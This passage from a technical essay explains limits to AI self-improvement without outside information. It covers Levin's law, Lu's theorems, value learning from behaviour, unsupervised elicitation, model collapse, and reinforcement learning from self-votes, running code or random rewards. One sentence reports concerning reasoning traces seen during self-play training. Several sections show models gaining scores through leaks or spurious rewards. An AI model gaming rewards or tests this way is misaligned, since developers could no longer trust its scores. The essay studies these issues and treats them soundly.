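The two theorems together apply to a closed system if we take s₀ as the vantage point and let r be the instruction to run the system for N rounds and output the predictor it has built. Suppose the developer connects a camera after a century of isolation. However the system has used the century, we can expect its predictor's total log loss on what the camera records to be lower than that of Solomonoff induction from s₀ by at most about K(N) bits plus a constant. If the developer chose N without regard to what the camera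 would record, the advantage is at most about a constant.

That still leaves much room for improvement, since no real program can carry out Solomonoff induction. The system may have come much closer to it during the century. But Solomonoff induction from s₀ has no information about the 30-bit constant either. When the constant's digits first appear before the camera, any predictor the system has built has an expected loss of about 30 bits on them, up to additive constants.

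The comparison works only for log loss. If the score is the number of wrong guesses, someone with enough uncomputable information could construct a sequence in which each bit is the one to which M_q assigns the lower probability. A predictor that always guesses the more probable bit under M_q would then be wrong every time. Of two programs that contain no information about the sequence, one always guessing 0 and the other always guessing 1, at least one would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally.

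### Changed code and changed access

A system can gain abilities because its code changes or because its access to outside answers changes, and Lu accounts for the two separately. In one of Lu's examples, an agent solves problems slowly and stores the answers in a table. The range of questions it can answer quickly may grow without end, though it has no new source of information. Another agent forwards every question to an outside service. If someone connects it to a service that can answer more questions, it can answer them too, with no change to its code.

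To state Lu's theorem, let A be the answers available inside the system's boundary and E those from outside. Even if the system revises its own improvement procedure, the whole process can decide only those sets of yes-or-no questions that an ordinary program could decide with access to A and E. If a program could compute E from A, access to A alone is enough.

To apply the theorem, we have to count every outside source of information, whether it contributes when people design the system, when the system learns from teachers or experiments, or when it is in use. A system that no longer consults its teacher still relies on what the teacher supplied. Sources that look trivial individually can also matter together. Lu imagines an infinite row of sources, some of which answer "yes" to every question and the rest "no". A one-line program could replace any one of them, but the row as a whole could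 encode the halting sequence.

This theorem is too coarse for the 30-bit constant. It concerns what programs can compute in principle, and for every possible value there is a program with that value built in. The system cannot determine which of these programs is right, a problem Lu covers with a separate result. If two possible situations give a system identical observations but require different answers, no rule can be right in both. Any reasoning or synthetic data the system computes from those observations will also be identical in both. The result has no additive constant, so it applies even to a single bit, for which Levin's bound is too loose to be useful. However, it rules out only guaranteed correctness, and a system may still guess well if one situation is much more common than the other.

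Lu also measured what better code can do when access stays the same. In one experiment, agents had to learn a secret of 12 binary digits by asking the kind of question described above, and some kinds of question came up more often than others in the task. After the common questions changed, one agent kept revising the program that chose its questions, while another agent's program was frozen. Averaged over the learning period, the answers the first agent had received were enough to settle 50 percent of the questions in the task, compared with 9 percent for the second. Both still needed 12 answers to learn the whole secret. A simple fixed strategy of always picking the question that would settle the most others reached 53 percent with far less computation.

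### Zenil's argument against self-improvement without outside signals

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, drew a much stronger conclusion from the data-processing inequality. The first version of the paper treats a language model in round t as a probability distribution Q_t and the true distribution of data as P. Each model trains its successor on a mixture of its own output and a share α_t of authentic data. If that share is zero, the successor depends on P only through its predecessor, so

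I(P;Q_{t+1}) ≤ I(P;Q_t).

Zenil concluded that intelligence cannot grow in a closed loop and that a system must degenerate if its share of authentic data tends to zero. As a remedy, Zenil proposed searching for short programs that could have generated the data, and believed this approach would escape the inequality.

The inequality itself is sound, and Levin's law gives a similar limit if P is fixed. The other steps do not follow from it:

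- A loop that preserves all its information about P also satisfies the inequality, so the inequality does not imply that models degenerate. Zenil's argument for degeneration rests on a separate effect of training on finite samples.
- Intelligence includes skill, which the inequality does not limit.
- A system that receives any authentic data at all is not closed, however small the share.
- A search for short programs is itself a form of processing, so the inequality applies to it too.

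Zenil has since revised the paper and retitled it *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. The revised version accepts both the data-processing inequality and Levin's law, and no longer claims that program search escapes them. It also shows that the share of authentic data can tend to zero without harm, provided the cumulative effect of that data is large enough. If every model reproduces its training mixture exactly, each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α_t, where α_t is that round's share of authentic data. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1 percent of the initial error remains after 99 rounds, and the error keeps shrinking towards zero. If the shares fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error never goes away.

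The revised argument is about what makes a change an improvement. A model that only learns to imitate itself can at best produce an exact copy of itself, so improvement requires another standard of success. Zenil says that the rules of chess, a proof checker or a measurement can provide one, because the model's own output does not determine their results. Zenil therefore does not count self-play as closed. Under the definition used here, however, the self-taught chess program is closed, and so is a theorem prover with a built-in proof checker. Of Zenil's three examples, only the measurement can give a system new information about its environment.

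Zenil tested both kinds of progress with 11,250 simple rules, each of which generates a sequence of bits. In the first experiment, programs had to predict the next 64 bits of a sequence from its first 16. Zenil kept those 16 bits fixed and let the programs search through longer and longer rules. At the largest search limit, a program that averaged over all the rules that fitted the 16 bits was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a small neural network trained on the same bits. More computation thus improved predictions from fixed data, but the program also had a list that was certain to include the right rule, which is itself a substantial amount of information.

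In the second experiment, three versions of the search started with eight bits and added one more in each of 14 rounds. The closed version added its own prediction. The second received the true bit at a random position, and the third received the true bit at the position where the remaining rules disagreed most.

| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Rules identified, out of 48 |
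|---|---|---|
| The system's own prediction | 54% | 1 |
| True bit, random position | 99% | 42 |
| True bit, most disputed position | 100% | 48 |

All three versions always agreed perfectly with the bits they had accepted, so the closed version could not detect that it was wrong by checking its own records. With well-chosen positions, the system found the rule after five rounds on average. This is about as fast as possible, since picking one rule out of 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits and the first eight observations supply at most 8. We would expect the closed version to fail given the law, so the experiment illustrates the law more than it tests it.

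The first title also claimed that artificial general intelligence is not near. The law does not support such a forecast, because developers can give their systems input. Lu also stresses that limits on what a system can compute in principle do not limit how fast its practical abilities grow. Zenil's more lasting concern is that a system doing open-ended science must also improve its own tests. It must choose what to measure and which instruments to build, and it could end up with tests that only confirm its existing assumptions.

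### How closed real systems are

A system that works without human help isn't necessarily closed, because it can still receive input all the time. A channel breaks closure only if its answers come from outside the system, as with the teacher's list of exam solutions.

| Channel | Compatible with closure | Counts as input |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Answers stored in the initial state | Answers that developers keep to themselves, or results on fresh data |
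| Clocks | Counting the steps of a simulated machine | Timing a real machine or reading the date |
| Tools | A built-in calculator or proof checker | Web search or a laboratory instrument |
| Users | No messages | Any question, correction or rating |

Such channels differ greatly in what they can reveal. A program's running time on a real machine carries information about the processor and its memory, which helps a system write faster code but not predict tomorrow's weather. A user who asks who won yesterday's election reveals that an election took place. A ten-kilobyte web page can hold up to 80,000 bits, while a person who answers one yes-or-no question a day provides at most one bit a day. At that rate, a system could still learn the 30-bit constant in a month if the person knew it and answered truthfully.

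A closed system could do a lot of AI research. If it has training data and test questions in its memory, it can train a model with a new learning algorithm and score it using only computation, because the score follows from the code and the data. The system could try thousands of designs and keep the best. But the stored test questions contain a limited amount of information about the world, and trying more designs cannot increase it. The system would need input to find out how well its models perform on new data, how fast they run on a new chip or whether people find them useful.

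Reports on self-improving agents do not always separate these cases. Lu discusses a 2026 classification by Duan and colleagues in which the highest level consists of systems that revise their own method of improvement. To show that such revisions work, Duan and colleagues require that successors perform better under comparable budgets and independent assessment. They consider it an open question whether the gains reliably accumulate over generations. The assessment becomes input if its results go back to the system, or if developers use them to decide which successor to keep. A study therefore needs to report what the assessors passed back before anyone can attribute steady gains to the system's own reasoning.

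## Whether a closed system can learn its designers' values

What a group of people want is a fact about them, so the non-growth law limits what a closed system can learn about it, just as it does for a physical constant. Unlike constants, values are things people write about at length and sometimes form only when a question comes up.

Suppose the founders of a medical charity want a closed system to write a complete policy for future grants. Its memory holds everything they have written and a record of every grant they have made. If they wrote that money should go where it saves the most years of life, and the records include the medical figures, the system can rank a thousand treatments that the founders never considered, because the ranking follows from what is in its memory.

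Without that written rule, the records may not determine the ranking. Grants to children's clinics could reflect a wish to save as many years of life as possible or a special concern for children. These motives would lead to different rankings of a cheap treatment that gives many old people five more years. The founders may also have no view yet on some questions. Whether they will want to treat animals may depend on what they see when they visit a farm next year.

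The system can settle by thinking only the questions whose answers follow from the records. It can work out that the records fit two different wishes and which treatments would distinguish them, but not which wish the founders have. The question about the animals has no answer yet, so the system can at most estimate how likely each answer is.

### A private goal and 1,024 value systems

In Proposition D.4, Lu states exactly when a rule can always give the right answer. Let W be a set of possible situations. For each situation w in W, let v(w) be everything the rule can observe and ℓ(w) be the required answer, 0 or 1. A rule that is right in every situation exists if and only if any two situations with the same v(w) also have the same ℓ(w). This condition is necessary because of the limit described earlier for a system that cannot tell two situations apart. It is sufficient because the rule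 can give each observation the one answer that all its situations share. This proves only that such a rule exists as a mathematical function. There may be no known way to find it or to compute it in a reasonable time.

Lu applies the proposition to a person who privately chooses a goal, b = 0 or b = 1, which the system has to return. Everything the system can observe without that person's help, including its own code, its stored reasoning and the history of people's interventions, is the same for both goals, so no rule can guarantee the right answer. A single truthful message containing b is enough, and the system can work without the person from then on. If some other channel reveals b, the person's message is unnecessary. Lu therefore attributes the need for human input to this particular arrangement, not to the halting problem.

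The system needs more messages when there are more candidates. Suppose the founders' records fit 1,024 value systems equally well, because they leave open ten independent questions with two possible answers each. By the same count as for the physical constant, the system needs at least ten yes-or-no answers to guarantee that it finds the right value system, since nine can tell apart only 512 candidates. If the founders contradict themselves one time in ten, the system needs at least 19 answers, by the earlier calculation for noisy experiments.

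Ten answers may also be too few, depending on which questions the system can ask. Suppose 1,023 of the candidates each contain one taboo, all different, and the last contains none. If the system can ask about only one taboo at a time, each "no" eliminates one candidate, so it may need 1,023 answers. Lu proves that one fewer answer than the number of candidates is always enough, provided that the system has a list of questions that can tell all the candidates apart.

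The system may not have to identify the right value system. If a vaccine programme is good according to all 1,024 candidates, the system can fund it without asking anyone. It needs answers only when a decision depends on which candidate is right.

### Behaviour and simplicity do not fix preferences

Choosing the simplest candidate might make the questions unnecessary. As the toy model of evolution by Ebtekar and colleagues illustrated, a learner that favours short programs can predict well if the true rule is simple, while a learner with no such preference does no better than chance on new cases.

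Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this remedy fails for values. They assume that the system can already predict a person's behaviour perfectly, so it only has to separate what the person wants from how well the person pursues it.

A policy π describes a person's behaviour by giving their action in every state of the environment. A reward function R represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each state. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The pair (p,R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

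Take a woman who sets her alarm for six every evening and turns it off every morning to sleep until eight. Most people would assume that she wants to get up early but lacks the willpower. Three strange explanations fit equally well:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same routine whatever the reward function is.
- She is perfectly rational, and her reward function gives 1 to exactly the actions she takes and 0 to all others.
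- She wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and her planner always pursues the opposite of its reward function.

A helper who accepted the ordinary explanation might move the alarm across the room, while one who thought her perfectly rational would leave it alone. Watching her for longer would not show which explanation is right, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, since a planner can ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, the loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

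They then ask whether Kolmogorov complexity can single out the sensible explanation. From any compatible pair, a short program can compute the policy by applying p to R. Other short programs turn the policy into the planner that ignores rewards, or into the reward function that approves of everything the person does. So for each of these degenerate pairs (p′,R′),

K(p′,R′) ≤ K(p,R) + c,

where (p,R) is any compatible pair, including the sensible one. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a constant of the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a short instruction, so a person's true wishes and their exact opposites are about equally complex.

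Armstrong and Mindermann further conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals. If none of this follows from behaviour alone, describing the sensible pair takes many more bits than describing the policy. They support this conjecture only with qualitative arguments.

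Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result depends on the reference machine, since a machine could have the sensible pair built in. They exclude such machines by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which the conversions between pairs are short, but there is no generally accepted definition of such a language.

A stronger objection is that the conjecture may be false. Perhaps human behaviour comes from goals and a flawed planner, and the shortest program for the behaviour contains both. The sensible pair could then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be longer by the few bits needed to convert it into them. A difference of ten bits would make the sensible pair about a thousand times as probable under the universal distribution m, but a different reasonable machine could easily change or reverse a difference that small. The system could also inspect the shortest program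 for parts that look like goals, or study brains as well as behaviour, but it would still need a criterion for which parts of the mechanism count as goals.

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions, and that a machine needs some too. One example is that people are roughly rational, with random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that starts from this assumption and then adapts its planner to the errors it observes. Such assumptions may be short enough to write into the initial code. A closed system could then learn a great deal about its designers' values from records of their behaviour, but the designers would have supplied the rule for reading those records as evidence.

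### Containing a description and acting on it

Suppose a closed system's library describes 1,024 value systems in full, with a million bits for each, and the designers' values are among them. The designers can identify theirs with a ten-bit number, which is much easier than writing out their values from scratch. But the library also describes values the designers don't hold, and containing the right description does not mean that it contains the number identifying that description as theirs.

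Even the right pointer only adds to what the system knows. A program that searches for winning chess moves could have a perfect account of its designers' values in memory and go on playing chess. The system's code must also direct it to choose actions according to that account. In a closed system, this direction has to come from the initial state, even if later versions rewrite the code that carries it out.

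The non-growth law does not address this second requirement, because a system's state can contain all the information about a target without that information affecting what the system chooses.

### The case for learning values by reflection

The strongest case for a closed system is that human writing contains a great deal of evidence about values. It includes laws, diaries, court judgments, apologies and complaints. People also write about when they acted from weakness or were deceived, the kind of judgement that Armstrong and Mindermann find missing from behaviour. If the designers tell the system to treat such judgements as evidence, it may be able to settle far more questions about their values from a library than the designers could answer in a lifetime. The ten open questions in the charity example might then be rare exceptions.

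Two proposals go further and define the target as the result of more thinking. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. In 2012, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more formal proposal, known as indirect normativity. It uses data about a person's brain to define a mathematical model of that person. The AI's goal is whatever this simulated person would decide on if given ample time and computing power in a simulated environment.

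Information theory offers these proposals real support. Let d be the stored data about a person, f the procedure for reflection, and y the result. A fixed machine can compute y from d and f, so

I((d,f):y) = K(y),

up to a constant. A closed system that starts with d and f therefore has all the information about y, even if the person has never thought about the matter. What looked like an unformed value becomes a long computation, and thinking makes the answer usable, as it does with the factors of a public key. Someone who accepts y as the definition of her values can't object that the system lacks information about them.

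However, the data d must describe the person well enough. A collection of someone's letters describes her less fully than a model of her brain would. If two people could have written the same letters but would reach different conclusions after reflection, Lu's proposition applies to them as it does to the private goal. Neither proposal requires the AI to be closed, so it could collect the missing data.

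Under Yudkowsky's condition that people should know more, what the founders would want also depends on facts about the world. For example, what they would want for fish may depend on whether fish feel pain. If a closed system's library doesn't settle that question, the system can work out what the founders would want in either case, but not which case is true.

The choice of f matters too, because people's answers can depend on how they reach them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a survey experiment in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. They also cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, who gave people a puzzle about risky choices and then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds about what was rational. A simulated person might end up with different values depending on which arguments came first. The designers must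 choose the order, or a rule for combining the results of many orders, and this choice is partly a value judgment.

The designers must also decide when reflection ends. If y is the view the person would hold after her last change of mind, finding y is a limit computation, and no general rule lets the system recognize when it has found y. Stopping after a thousand simulated years avoids this problem, but then the result may depend on the number of years chosen.

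### Experiments without new human labels

Researchers have tested how much a language model can learn about human judgements from its initial training, in which it only learns to predict text, mostly written by people. Developers usually then turn the model into an assistant by training it on labels, which are people's verdicts on particular answers. In unsupervised elicitation, researchers try to bring out what the model has already learned without using labels.

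Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It searches for a set of labels D that gives a high value to

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

Here P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled true. It does not stand for mutual information here. The number α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change if U rises. Early on, it sometimes accepts a change that lowers U, which helps it recover from a bad start.

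Wen and colleagues fine-tuned models from Llama, a family of freely available language models, on ICM's labels. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of models trained on labels from people or answer keys.

| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct answers) |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct answers) |
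| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's verdict on each pair) |

They also trained an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train the assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on conversation and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post on Anthropic's blog by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an assistant based on Haiku 3.5 that outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

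No one labelled the training examples for ICM, but people had supplied a great deal of other information. The models had learned from human text. The researchers chose the examples, wrote the rules about contradictions and told the model to judge which reply was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". A reward model that Anthropic uses for its products scored the Sonnet assistants. Wen and colleagues say that people would still have to write the principles a model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended.

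"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also describes a task that its method, ICM, could not solve. An imagined person prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and the model is asked only which of two poems is better. ICM did no better than chance. The model had surely learned the word "sun", but it had no way to know that the preference depended on it. One sentence stating the preference would have supplied that information.

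### What the labels contributed

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that much simpler methods work nearly as well. In one, they showed the model a few examples with random labels before asking for its verdict. This closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between the model's performance with no examples and its performance with many correctly labelled ones. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, so the improvement must have come from what the model already contained. The examples mainly clarified what kind of task it was. Reusing the model's own verdicts as examples and removing contradictions closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap.

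These results came from training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly ten more percentage points, while most of the unsupervised methods did not improve and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, as we would expect if the labels contain information about the task that the model lacks.

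They also found a leak in the test on misconceptions. The rule against contradictions required all the wrong answers to a question to receive the same label, and the researchers had used the answer key to group them. If a question had four wrong answers and the model could easily tell that one was wrong, the rule led it to label the other three wrong too. Some of the 90.9 percent may therefore reflect information from the answer key. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before it had labelled 256 examples. Without correct labels, a user would not have known when to stop.

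*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, a set of initial probabilities, and proves that self-improvement succeeds when this prior approximates the process that generated the data well. The search for coherent labels uses no supervision, but the paper classifies the whole process, including the earlier training, as semi-supervised.

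### Moral judgements

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral questions with four openly available models. On a sample of 2,024 everyday judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81 percent accurate for every model. On a second set of questions, ICM raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 65 to 86 percent on everyday morality, but only from 52 to 60 percent on utilitarian comparisons, where the model judges which of two experiences is more pleasant.

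"Accurate" here means that the model agreed with people other researchers had paid to label the questions. For the second set, the labellers were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset's creators discarded questions on which the labellers disagreed too much. The results are good evidence that models learn widely shared moral judgements from text, but much weaker evidence about values that divide people or about what a particular group of designers wants.

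Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models affirm human rights equally for 213 groups of people. The untrained models failed on 12.0 percent of statements, their chatbot versions on 9.9 percent and ICM on 4.1 percent. Some statements are about how the world is and others about how it should be. A model that denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country may be describing the situation there rather than expressing a prejudice. All the models did better when the statements used the word "should".

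### When the model finds the wrong concept

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several related methods on harder data. They included the less compute-intensive method that reuses the model's own verdicts, but not ICM itself. Some of the other methods use a probe, a formula that computes a verdict from the model's internal activity.

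In one test, the models had to judge political statements either by whether they were true or by which side they favoured. When the instructions specified political side, every method followed them. When the instructions specified truth, the verdicts still matched political side more closely for every method except those that combined many probes of one type. The instructions named the right concept, but the methods mostly followed whichever concept was more prominent in the model. In another test, adding a remark that a fictional character agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points.

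They also mixed mathematics with political claims about how things ought to be. The methods assigned about equal confidence to both, whereas a good method would have assigned high confidence to the mathematics and low confidence to the politics. A closed system that treated its designers' values this way would give firm answers to questions that its data don't settle.

Some of the probes needed one more bit of human input. An unsupervised probe can separate statements into two groups without showing which group is true, much as behaviour fits both a set of wishes and its exact opposite. The researchers chose the direction that agreed better with the correct labels, because a wrong choice would reverse every verdict.

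Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people want to use these methods where they have no correct labels for comparison. One method learned from labels on an easier task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger, but it too confused truth with political side. In such statements, the two never conflict. If truth and political side were the only candidates, one reliable label for a true statement from the disfavoured side would be enough to tell them apart.

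## Training on self-generated data and reasoning traces

Unsupervised elicitation uses a model's own judgments as labels. Developers also run longer loops, in which a language model answers thousands of questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then repeats the process. Some of these loops have raised test scores by 20 points or more without correct answers from outside. The non-growth law allows this, but any information about the right answers must have entered the loop somewhere.

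### Where information enters a training loop

The earlier bound on trained weights applies to every round of such a loop. The new weights can carry no more information about the world than the initial weights V₀, the prompts X, the random numbers S for sampling and training, and the record R of all rewards and filter decisions combined.

The initial weights usually supply most of the information, because the model has already learned from human writing. Prompts can add more. For example, a set of exam questions shows what the examiners consider worth asking. The random numbers add nothing if they are independent of everything else.

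Rewards and filters can add information, depending on how they work. If an expert picks the best of eight answers, each choice can add up to three bits. If a program picks the answer that the model itself rates highest, the choice adds nothing, because R follows from V₀, X and S. A right-or-wrong reward based on the true answer is like an attempt at the password lock. If the model succeeds one time in a thousand, each reward adds only about 0.01 bits on average. Developers can also add information, for example by stopping training when the test score peaks.

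### What a reasoning trace can add

A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes between the question and its answer. The model computes the trace T from its weights V, the question X and random numbers. If the random numbers have no connection to the correct answer Y, then

I(Y;(V,X,T)) = I(Y;(V,X)).

The trace therefore adds no information about the answer on average, although a random step may occasionally be a lucky guess.

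Traces still make models more accurate, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. To multiply 3,847 by 2,916 in one go, it would have to fit the whole calculation into that limit. If it writes out the partial products, each step is small, and the last one is an addition. The trace lets the model use information that the question already contained.

In *Spurious Rewards*, for example, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's freely available Qwen family, on the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. The model wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to work out the output itself. It got 61 percent of those answers right, compared with 28 percent of its answers in ordinary prose.

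When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the model's accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent, which suggests that its success with code was not just a result of using code for easier problems. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. The sentence selects a method that the first model had learned to use well and the Llama model had not, but it contains no information about the answer to any problem.

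Choosing the most common answer across several traces can help too. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and any particular wrong answer at most 5 percent of the time. A single trace is usually wrong, but the most common answer among 64 traces is almost always right. The weights already made the right answer the most probable one, and sampling revealed which answer that was.

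### Model collapse

A training loop can also lose information. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text that its predecessor had written. After nine generations, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this "model collapse". The degradation was much milder when they kept a tenth of the original human text in the training data.

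One cause is random sampling. Suppose one in every thousand words in the original data is "jackrabbit". The first model learns the exact word frequencies in a thousand-word sample of that data, and each later model does the same with a sample of its predecessor's output. The first sample has a 37 percent chance of not containing "jackrabbit". If the word is missing, every model gives it a probability of zero. Rare words and facts therefore tend to disappear first.

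Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the outcome depends on whether developers discard the earlier data. Suppose the original data are noisy measurements of a constant, and the first model's estimate is their average, with an expected squared error of v. Each model then generates the same number of equally noisy measurements around its own estimate. If every new model averages only the latest set, each generation adds v to the expected squared error, which reaches 10v after ten generations.

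If every model averages all the data so far, the nth set makes up only one nth of the data and adds v/n² to the error. The error is about 1.55v after ten generations and never exceeds π²v/6, or about 1.64v. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound with the same factor for linear regression and found a similar contrast in experiments with language models. In the example, however, the generated data never improve the estimate. The error cannot fall below v because only the original measurements carry information about the constant.

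Later work suggests that the original warnings about model collapse were too general. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of the term and argued that the most catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* concludes that the outcome depends on more than the share of synthetic data, since replacing, accumulating and correcting data have very different effects. Developers who train a model on its own output usually filter or score that output first, so the result depends heavily on how good the check is.

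### Three sources of reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Three experiments from 2025 did this without human answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues let a model invent programming tasks and checked its solutions by running code. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Shao and colleagues assigned rewards at random.

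The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training. The tests differ between rows, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

| Experiment | Source of reward | Qwen model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Running programs | 40.2 → 50.4 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Zuo and colleagues | Majority vote | 31.1 → 54.9 | 26.8 → 35.0 |
| Shao and colleagues | Coin tosses | 49.4 → 70.8 | Little change or a decline |

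### Rewards from running code

Each task in Absolute Zero involves a program, an input and the output the program produces from it. In some tasks, the model must predict the output. In others, it must find an input that leads to a given output. In the rest, it receives half of a list of inputs and outputs, with a short description, and must write a program that works for the whole list.

The same model invents the tasks. If it solves a task in a fraction r of its attempts, it receives a reward of 1 − r for proposing it, but nothing if r is 0 or 1. A task that it solves one time in four therefore earns 0.75. When the model always or never solves a task, every attempt gets the same result, so it can't learn anything by comparing them.

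The loop started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The best of the resulting 7-billion-parameter models scored 1.8 points higher on average than the best comparable model that had trained on problems collected by people. Zhao and colleagues call this training with "zero data", but the initial models had already trained on a great deal of human text and code. The gains also depended on the initial model, and were 5.7 points for a Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion.

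A closed system could run this loop, because the Python interpreter is a program that the system can contain. Zhao and colleagues accepted only tasks whose programs gave the same output in two runs, to exclude programs that depend on chance. Like the self-taught chess program, the model gained skill but no new information about the world.

The check covered only the answers. During training with the Llama model, Zhao and colleagues occasionally saw reasoning traces they found concerning, and they called for more work on safety in this kind of training.

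### Rewards from a majority vote

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers each test question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. The model never receives the correct answers, but it trains on the same questions that researchers then use to test it.

AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American school competition. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on these problems, although only 37 percent of the labels were right at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92 percent of the rewards were still right because the model's wrong answers were scattered. Suppose the true answer is 3, and ten attempts give 7 three times and seven other wrong numbers once each. The label is 7, so the three 7s are wrongly rewarded, but the other seven answers correctly get 0.

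The 92 percent is less reassuring than it sounds, because when the label is wrong, every rewarded answer is wrong too. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can then become more popular with each round, and proposes using a tool check to correct this. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that voting discards much of the information in individual answers, and that the most common answer is not always correct.

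Taking more samples helps if the majority vote went wrong by chance, but if the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to select that answer as the label. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some errors in such labels generally require external supervision to identify or correct.

The method works best on problems the model can already partly solve. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five difficulty levels and trained a smaller Qwen model on each separately. Its accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. On the easiest level, its average answer also shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, so longer traces are not always better.

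### How random rewards can raise scores

Shao and colleagues compared several kinds of reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewards for correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewards for matching a common wrong answer by 24.1.

As with the random labels in unsupervised elicitation, the improvement had to come from somewhere else. Shao and colleagues trace it to a detail of GRPO, the training method. The model answers each question several times, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the rewards are random, these changes should cancel out on average. But GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one round.

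If the limit is 20 percent in either direction, a token with a probability of 10 percent can rise to 12 percent before clipping blocks further increases. A token with a probability of 90 percent would have to reach 108 percent, which is impossible, so clipping never blocks its increases, though it does block decreases below 72 percent. Random changes therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already prefers.

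One such preference in this model was for writing Python, and the share of its answers that used Python rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent. Random rewards thus had much the same effect as the sentence about Python. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, runs no longer improved reliably, and some got better or worse by chance. Random rewards usually did little good or even did harm in Llama and OLMo models, which had no equally useful habit.

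Python cannot be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that rewards of this kind also helped a Llama model on two types of logic puzzle, although the model almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train an OLMo model on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A prompt can bring out useful behaviour for training to reinforce, even when the reward carries no information about correctness.

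### Memorized tests and low starting scores

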